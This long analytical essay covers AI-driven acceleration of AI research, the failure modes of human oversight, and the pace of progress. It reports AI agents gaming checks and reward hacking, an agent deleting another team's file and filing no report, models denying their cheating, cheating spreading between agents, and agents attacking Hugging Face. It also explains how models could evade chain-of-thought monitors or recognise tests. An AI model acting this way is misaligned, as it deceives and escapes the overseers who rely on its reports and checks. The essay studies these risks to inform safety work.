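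Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important findings for judging how strong the loop is, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, since METR says much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

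Anthropic also dropped a planned METR check of how the company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now gives public figures on how the company allocates its computing power and on the share of research done by AI. These figures would be more convincing if METR had been able to finish its check.

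### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than a factor of two, according to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the developer's methods use that compute. Suppose that each used to add one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while training compute still adds one, methods must add three, so they have to improve three times as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) puts the speedup at 2.5 to 3 times, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's estimate.

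Better methods come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which makes new ones harder to find. Cotra's final guess is that AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, as if each had ten working days for every day that passed. This speedup is worth more than having ten times as many staff, who would have to wait for one another and coordinate their work.

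Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's guess, but such reports have been unreliable before. In a poll of 130 Anthropic researchers in March 2026, the median answer was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

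Greenblatt uses the same kind of reasoning in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, but guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough to double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that they would need to be roughly 40 times as fast, about ten times the speed-up it was seeing. If a factor of five is enough, further improvements in AI researchers will have large effects on progress, but if it takes a factor of 40, the loop is weak and something else probably explains much of the doubling.

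Extra chips for experiments may explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test will buy more computing power to test them. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers must work 7.4 times as fast to triple the speed of software progress through labour alone, but only 4.2 times as fast if the company also doubles its computing power for experiments. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half, not 80%.

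METR's finding about training compute doesn't address Tadepalli's point, which concerns the chips used to test ideas, not those used to train the finished model. Still, if Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, AI indirectly caused whatever those chips contributed. The two estimates may differ more in what they attribute to AI than in what they imply happened. The difference becomes important if chips run short, because AI labour would achieve much less without them.

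### Three agent-workdays for every human one

OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the number only adds up how long the agents ran and divides the total into eight-hour days, so it doesn't show that research became three or four times as productive. A researcher who leaves three agents running all day adds three agent-workdays to the total even if the idea they are working on fails. The figure does show that agents have become a routine part of research at OpenAI, but the company expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

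In November, OpenAI published a second report, on how uneven its agents' abilities are. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some of the results. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day.

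The 46% figure is lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. The best public models succeed about half the time on METR tasks that would take a person 27 hours. On OpenAI's own research, agents succeed about half the time on work that would take a person around three hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scoring differ, but it suggests that real research is much harder for AI than test tasks of the same length. But if the time horizon on real research also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 27 hours in less than a year.

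### Expected progress and observed progress

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but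 found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows for that, and a threshold that a company could declare met only in hindsight would be a poor warning. But the filing is evidence of what Anthropic expects and adds little to METR's measurements. Cotra, who had read METR's public report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold based on observed progress.

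Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also expects that progress can continue into recursive self-improvement. In September he described the dangers of this acceleration and said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He thinks no company has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

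Both companies therefore expect the loop to get stronger. They deserve to be taken seriously because they have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but they also have a reason to sound confident, since investors pay more for companies they expect to grow. Companies can be penalized for misleading investors in a securities filing, but this discourages false statements about the present much more than honest mistakes about the future.

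### Reasons for doubt

Most of the evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, which is its most obvious weakness. Developers can train a model on such tasks automatically by rewarding it whenever a program confirms that its answer is right. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures and found it on three, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in work where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

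This objection has less force for AI research than for most other work because so much of AI research can be checked. Researchers can measure whether a change to a training method lowers the model's error rate. But small experiments can mislead, and the benefit may show up only on a full-scale model, after an expensive run. The agents that did so well on Anthropic's supervision problem had a clear score to aim for, and their solution still didn't carry over cleanly to the larger models.

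Faster coding doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding used to take half an engineer's time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, output could at most double, however fast the coding became. An eightfold rise in code means either that AI has sped up the other work too, or that people now write a lot of code they would once have considered not worth writing. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses this kind of reasoning to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers have become, though some of his colleagues disagree with his model. One person who responded to his argument described testing product ideas much faster than before but finding good ones about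 as often.

Anthropic answers that breakthroughs were never the main source of progress. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, come years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. This is a good argument that AI can speed up research without original ideas, but a weaker argument that progress will keep accelerating. If current methods stop producing gains and the next step needs another idea as important as the Transformer, making small improvements faster will only get researchers to that point sooner.

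The sceptics therefore give good reason to doubt that a runaway has begun, but little reason to doubt that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR's doubling fits a loop with r above 1, but it also fits a one-time gain from handing over the easiest work. Cotra's point about harder ideas suggests how to tell the two apart, because a one-time gain would wear off. Good ideas would run out faster while the number of human researchers grew no faster than before, so AI would have to speed up the researchers more each year just to keep Anthropic at twice its old pace. If spending on chips keeps growing as before, a fall back in the pace during 2027 would mean that diminishing returns outweigh the gains from AI, while a climb to three or four times the old rate would mean that the loop is driving its own acceleration.

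## How people could lose the ability to understand and correct AI

Faster AI research would be less worrying if people could still understand what the resulting systems do and step in when something goes wrong. They could lose that ability in four ways. Engineers may not know how a model works inside, experts may be unable to judge its output, a company's staff may not have time to read all of that output, and institutions may react too late.

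| Failure | What people rely on now | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how the model works inside | Interpretability research, tests, the model's written reasoning | Sheer complexity, and models that recognise tests or reason without writing |
| Experts can't judge the output | Expert review and automatic checks | Work beyond the experts, and agents that fool the checks |
| Staff can't read it all | Other AI systems that flag suspicious work | Missed cases, false alarms, and monitors that nobody checks |
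| Institutions react too late | Safety teams, outside evaluators, the law | Reviews that take longer than building the next model |

### Inside the model

Engineers write a program that trains the model instead of writing the model directly. Training adjusts billions of numbers in tiny steps until the model does better at its tasks, but it doesn't label what any of the numbers is for. Pachocki (2026) calls AI "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind*.

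Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small Claude model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which was not how it had computed the answer. The tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

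More than a year later, Pachocki still compares interpretability to neuroscience. He says researchers can identify small mechanisms, but the action of the whole system "evades a description we can fully understand". He adds that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and become harder to interpret as the models improve. Researchers can therefore use interpretability to answer some narrow questions about a model, but they can't yet use it to certify that the model has no dangerous aims.

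People often rely on things without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain it, because they could see its effects on patients. Developers likewise test how a model behaves and infer how it will behave in use, but the inference fails if the model can tell when it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that this behaviour is now a major practical obstacle to safety testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its own limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

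### Reading a model's reasoning

Besides the unreadable numbers inside a model and its finished answer, people can inspect the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one AI model to read the reasoning of another while it worked on coding tasks. Reading the reasoning could expose cheating far better than watching only what the model did, and the monitoring model could be the weaker of the two.

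This method may fail if developers punish a model during training for writing down a plan to cheat, because the model could learn to cheat without writing the plan down. OpenAI has therefore tried to reward or penalise only the results, so that the model has no direct incentive to disguise its reasoning. Pachocki says the company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect that reasoning from pressure to look good.

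*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) described the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning as "new and fragile". Pachocki co-wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. A later OpenAI study still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor, but by September 2026 Pachocki was reporting that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons.

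One reason people could lose the ability to understand and correct AI is that agents now mix reasoning with communication. An agent writes to people, other agents and software tools as it works, and developers have to train many of those messages to be accurate and safe. If the agent does part of its planning in these messages, that training also shapes the plan, and the model can learn to make its plans look good.

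Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. A model that can control which reasoning it writes down could leave out whatever a monitor checks for.

Finally, models have become much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. If a model needs to write twenty steps to solve a problem, a monitor can read them. If a later model solves the same problem without writing any, the steps still happen somewhere in the network, but the monitor has nothing to read.

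Pachocki gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the method is failing. But he calls it OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked, and a chief scientist has little to gain from announcing that it is going badly. He thinks better training could restore some of the lost visibility, and he hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that track the network's internal activity directly. Such monitors depend on the same unfinished science as interpretability, although one might learn to detect deception without anyone being able to explain how.

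### Checking an answer without understanding it

Not understanding an AI system matters less if people can check its work, as they can with a mathematical proof. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices, or grids of numbers, takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. Decades of human work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true answer to be 2. Andreas Maier (2026) describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

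The exponent has a formal proof in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Someone who never grasps why the exponent stops at 9/4 can still be sure that it does, if they trust Lean's small core of rules and read the statement being proved and the definitions it uses, which take up about a page. If the definition of "exponent" were wrong, Lean would accept a correct proof of something else, so people still need to understand that page, though not the rest of the proof.

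Matrix multiplication also shows why checking can be much easier than doing. Suppose an untrusted machine returns C as the product of A and B. Pick a random column r of zeros and ones, and compare

**A × (B × r) with C × r**

If C is right, the two always match. If C is wrong, they match at most half the time, so the chance that a wrong answer passes 20 tests is less than one in a million. Each test takes on the order of n² operations because it never multiplies two full grids. For grids with 10,000 rows, all 20 tests together take about 170 times less work than multiplying A and B by the ordinary method. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised the check in the 1970s, and it works just as well if the machine that produced C is malicious and far cleverer than the person using it.

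This works only if people can state exactly what counts as success and can check the action before it takes effect. Much of what AI systems do fails at least one of these conditions.

| AI action | Can people state success exactly? | Can they check before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes | Yes |
| Making a program faster | Mostly, by comparing outputs | Yes, but tests cover only some inputs |
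| Designing a drug | Partly | Yes, but trials take years |
| Working in a live computer network | Partly, with a list of forbidden actions | Only if the agent waits for approval |
| Advising a government on strategy | No | Rarely |
| Training a successor to hold human values | No | Only with tests it may recognise |

The last row is the troubling one because it describes the work that AI companies hope to automate. No one has written a definition of "aligned" that a program like Lean could check. If AI improves faster at tasks people can score, it will get better at building powerful models sooner than at making them trustworthy. Pachocki makes a similar point about current training methods, saying that they generally improve easily measured abilities faster than other abilities.

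A proof also establishes only that its theorem is true. Lean could verify an agent's proof while the same agent was copying files it was not allowed to access.

### Agents that fool the check

When a check decides whether an agent has succeeded, the agent can satisfy the check without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is the best-measured way in which AI output already misleads the people who rely on it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

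Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so cheating can't simply be an unavoidable result of capability, and some developers evidently know how to reduce it. But even the lowest rate is worrying when agents do many tasks. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of tasks, independently each time, has less than a 2% chance of completing 500 tasks without cheating. Real work may offer fewer temptations than the test scenarios, which would lower the rate. But graders can count only the cheating they recognise, so the true rate could also be higher.

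The UK AI Security Institute gave AI models hacking tasks with explicit rules and used another model to look for violations in the full record of their reasoning and actions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models cheated and most would not admit it when asked, so asking a model is not a substitute for checking what it did. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitoring model may miss some violations.

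Agents that work together are harder to correct than agents that work alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents shared a record of one another's submissions, and Vaid varied what they saw there. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated even when the record was empty. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated.

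Having an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat helped only somewhat, as 34% of the agents who had seen it still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with a clean record, compared with 32% of those who had seen no cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

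The agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which comes close to inviting them to cheat. Vaid's percentages therefore probably overstate how often agents would cheat under stricter instructions. The comparisons between groups are more reliable because the groups differed only in what the agents saw. These comparisons suggest that a developer who catches one cheat may also have to remove every trace of it that other agents could read.

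### More than anyone can read

People may not check even the AI work they are able to judge, because there is too much of it. Companies have responded by having AI systems read the output of other AI systems and pass anything suspicious to a person. How well this works depends heavily on the quality of the monitoring systems.

Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 involves something seriously wrong. A monitor catches 95% of the 100 bad tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, which produces 95 real problems and 9,999 false alarms. If the staff can investigate 500 flags a day, they will find about five of the 100 bad tasks. If the monitor wrongly flagged one good task in 10,000 instead, there would be about 195 flags, and the staff could check them all and find all 95 real problems.

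AI monitoring can work at enormous scale if the monitor is very accurate and someone can confirm that it is. Random spot checks help less than one might expect. If people carefully read 1,000 of a day's million tasks and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% are bad, but that still allows for up to about 3,000 bad tasks.

The available records suggest that agents are not yet good at evading this kind of oversight. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case "if applied". The weak point was whether a person or an automated system was reading the records the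 agents left.

Casper and Mindermann worry about always relying on another AI system to oversee AI. Frontier developers increasingly use AI oversight internally, even in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify it. If the monitor and the agent come from the same family of models, they may also share blind spots, in which case adding more monitors of the same kind would not help much.

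### Institutions that react too late

People still have to act on a warning, and that takes time, whether safety teams stop a run, outside evaluators dispute a company's account, or governments pass laws. On 5 November, METR published its opinion on whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold as of mid-July, nearly four months earlier. At the recent rate of progress, the length of task that models can finish can double in that time. Even a careful evaluation can therefore come out after a newer model has become the greater concern.

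Institutions can also misread a warning that reaches them in time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face mainly as a security problem. It only later concluded that the attack was driven by models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The diagnosis matters because repairing the security hole the agents used doesn't address why they looked for one.

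Fortune (2026) asked that week whether the incident would finally bring regulation. The most visible early response was instead an alliance of dozens of companies, led by Nvidia, to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Many of the same companies also signed a letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). There is a reasonable case for this, because defenders need good tools too, but the response was aimed at a threatened ban and barely addressed agents that attack without orders. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

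Institutions are slow partly because they lack the will to act faster. Casper and Mindermann note that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and they call for stronger incentives to use them. In principle, this failure is the easiest of the four to fix because it requires no scientific discovery.

### Safe because the models are not capable enough

The clearest public attempt to assess all this together for one company is METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment.

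Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

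The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Because the review is critical, the veto is less of a concern than the narrow evidence.

The most important question is whether the case for low risk depends mainly on good alignment or on limited capability. Good alignment would keep protecting people as models improved, but limited capability protects them less with every release. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put a similar risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Less than a year later, Anthropic called the risk "low". The two reports cover different models and the change in wording may mean little, but it is what one would expect if capability were growing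 faster than the means of checking it. The 2026 report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which covers Claude among other models.

### What to infer from the July attack

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but argues that a more capable swarm of agents with the same degree of misalignment could have been catastrophic. He worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that the problem is not limited to one company, since similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

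The inference holds only if capability keeps rising, misalignment stays about as bad, and defences don't catch up. The evidence is strongest for rising capability. The evidence on misalignment is mixed. Pachocki says that GPT‑6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, and Astra's successor has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. But Pachocki also warns that alignment may not improve faster than intelligence does. Defences could improve too, because the models that find ways into computers can also help to close them. Amodei says only that such a swarm "could" exist by his deadline, between March and September 2027, so it will soon be possible to check whether he was right.

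Sceptics see a strange accident under unusual conditions. ABC News points out that all the autonomous attacks disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta happened in tests for which the companies had deliberately removed safeguards. Some of its analysts complained that warnings of AI attacks on whole societies are usually vague and hypothetical. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, the security researcher Hamiel (2026) accepts that AI is making real advances in hacking, but cautions that the world is complex and such advances often don't have the effects people expect.

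These are good reasons to doubt any particular story about the end of the internet, but weaker reasons to dismiss the incident. A company's strongest models run first, and with the fewest restrictions, in its internal tests. If agents do something nobody foresaw, that is a likely place for it. People can also doubt the grand forecasts and still be alarmed. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, expects more incidents like this and objects that companies keep patching problems afterwards instead of thinking ahead. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm to attack hospitals.

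Amodei and the sceptics disagree mainly about how well the July incident predicts later ones. If the agents' behaviour came from something common to how companies train models, it will recur in more severe forms. Better tests will mostly prevent it if the cause was a badly designed test. The British institute found cheating in all five models it tested, which supports the first explanation but doesn't show how much damage to expect.

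### Losing influence with no single failure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without the kind of noticeable event assumed so far, such as a cheat, an attack or a missed deadline. Its starting point is that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without humans. Firms needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and stories and ideas spread only if people cared to repeat them. People had explicit control through votes and purchases, and implicit control because these systems depended on their participation.

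AI could gradually remove the need for people to take part in the economy and government, through decisions that are each sensible. A ministry might let AI draft its rules, then let it answer objections to them. As people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to keep it in others. People who earn less have less money to influence politics, and a government that depends less on its citizens has less reason to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this passive loss of control, if it ran to completion, could be effectively irreversible.

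People might hand over decisions to AI so gradually that nobody raises the alarm. If, hypothetically, they handed over a tenth of their remaining decisions each year, no single year would look like a turning point. Yet after seven years they would make fewer than half of the decisions they began with, and after 22 years fewer than a tenth.

One objection is that people would notice the problem and object. If AI systems do what their users want, a citizen could ask one whether her interests were starting to count for less and what to do about it, and millions of people with excellent advisers should be harder to push aside than people are now. One reply, based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, is that knowing about the problem doesn't solve it when each firm or country would lose by stopping alone. People have long understood arms races and still take part in them. This reply is strongest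 for rival states and weakest within a democracy, where a majority can pass rules that bind everyone at once, as long as it acts while its votes still count.

If AI systems take the influence that people lose, against everyone's wishes, they are misaligned. If the systems' owners take it, that is power concentration. A gradual loss of influence therefore adds little to the list of known dangers, except that I think it could lead to either of these without a plot or a malfunction, and safeguards built to detect plots and malfunctions would miss it.

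Income from property is a more hopeful comparison. Retired people do no paid work, yet they keep their savings, their votes and considerable political power. But they live among workers who expect to retire and who staff the courts and banks that protect those savings. Nobody has seen how well property and voting rights survive when a whole population's work is no longer needed, which is the main reason to treat the argument's conclusion as a serious possibility rather than a forecast.

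The paper helps least with timing. A process without a decisive event has no obvious start. People are already handing over routine decisions, and this would look much the same whether it led to disempowerment or just to better software. A more useful sign would be whether people can still take those decisions back. A company that could return to human staff within a month still controls the work it has delegated, but it loses that control once everyone who knew how to do the work has left, however well the software behaves.

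## How the speed of progress changes each danger

Fast progress is dangerous if AI changes a great deal before a software maker can repair a flaw, a parliament can pass a law, or a company can take work back from AI. How much AI changes in that time depends on several processes that move at different speeds.

### The clocks

Frontier models are improving fastest. Kinniment and colleagues found that the time horizon of these models doubles about every 3.6 months. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

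The pace of AI progress is easier to measure than the level of capability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. METR (2026) reported that its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when it changed its task set in January 2026.

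Open-weight models trail the frontier by some months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated the delay in hacking ability at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reached a similar figure. Across all abilities, Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January. Public tests may understate the delay, though. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a delay of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private questions.

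Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its trained parameters in November. This open model repeated the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made that spring, which AISI had warned in July might not happen. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched a model Anthropic had released in June, so the open release came about five months later.

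Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two of ten, too few tries to show which is better. Each successful attack cost about $42, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. The test shows that the open model caught up with the closed one, but the networks had no human defenders, so it doesn't show that either could beat a well-run security team.

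Defenders respond at different speeds. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but customers then have to install the fix. Legislation is much slower. The EU's AI Act came into force 39 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add rules for models of that kind. Governments can move faster by issuing orders. In June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the American government used export controls to make the company bar foreign nationals from Mythos.

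The speed of adoption varies most. Claude went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to more than 80% in about 15 months. At the other extreme, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption in safety-critical fields trails technical ability by decades. Their essay is the best-known case for expecting slow change.

| Clock | Recent value | For comparison |
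|---|---|---|
| Frontier models improve | Time horizon doubles in 3.6 months | Seven months in the trend from 2019 to early 2025 |
| Open-weight models catch up on hacking | Four to seven months | Six to ten months through most of 2025 |
| Software makers repair flaws | 90 days is a common deadline | Installing the repair takes extra time |
| Governments change the rules | 39 months for the EU's AI Act | Two months for an American export order |
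| Organisations adopt AI | 15 months for coding at Anthropic | Decades in safety-critical fields, according to Narayanan and Kapoor |

### What a few months are worth

A simple formula converts a delay into a difference in time horizon:

**ratio = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)**

Suppose a rival is eight months behind the leader. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the leader's time horizon is about 4.7 times as long as the rival's. If they double every seven months, it is only about 2.2 times as long. If defenders need six months to prepare, the time horizon of attackers' models meanwhile becomes about 3.2 times as long at the faster pace and about 1.8 times as long at the slower one.

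Time horizon is only a rough stand-in for capability, so a leader with 4.7 times the horizon doesn't have 4.7 times the power. Multiplying the horizon by the same amount doesn't always take the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The estimates for single models are also very uncertain. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20.

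Progress on real work may also be slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap wouldn't change the ratios in the example, because it would shrink the leader's and the rival's horizons by the same factor. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the seven-month column of the calculation may fit real work better than the 3.6-month column.

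Faster progress can worsen misuse or power concentration, depending on whether the delay between the leader and its rivals shrinks. Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6. If rivals stay eight months behind, the leader's advantage rises from 2.2 times to 4.7 times, but defenders have as much warning as before. If rivals speed up enough to keep that advantage at 2.2 times, they will be only about four months behind, and defenders will lose about half their warning. In hacking, the delay has shortened since 2025, so the loss of warning is the more visible effect there.

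### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an AI capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. During this time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, offers the idea as an alternative to trying to permanently prevent dangerous models from spreading.

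Toner expects permanent restriction to fail because matching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper, even as building the best model in the world gets more expensive. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

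Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to fit on consumer hardware match frontier performance sooner, within a year.

Several things shrink a buffer. Developers can copy a rival's model by training their own on its output, a method called distillation. An American official has accused Moonshot AI of doing this to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Somebody might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, with almost no warning. And a buffer helps only once people recognise the danger, so if developers fail to test for a capability, its buffer runs down unnoticed.

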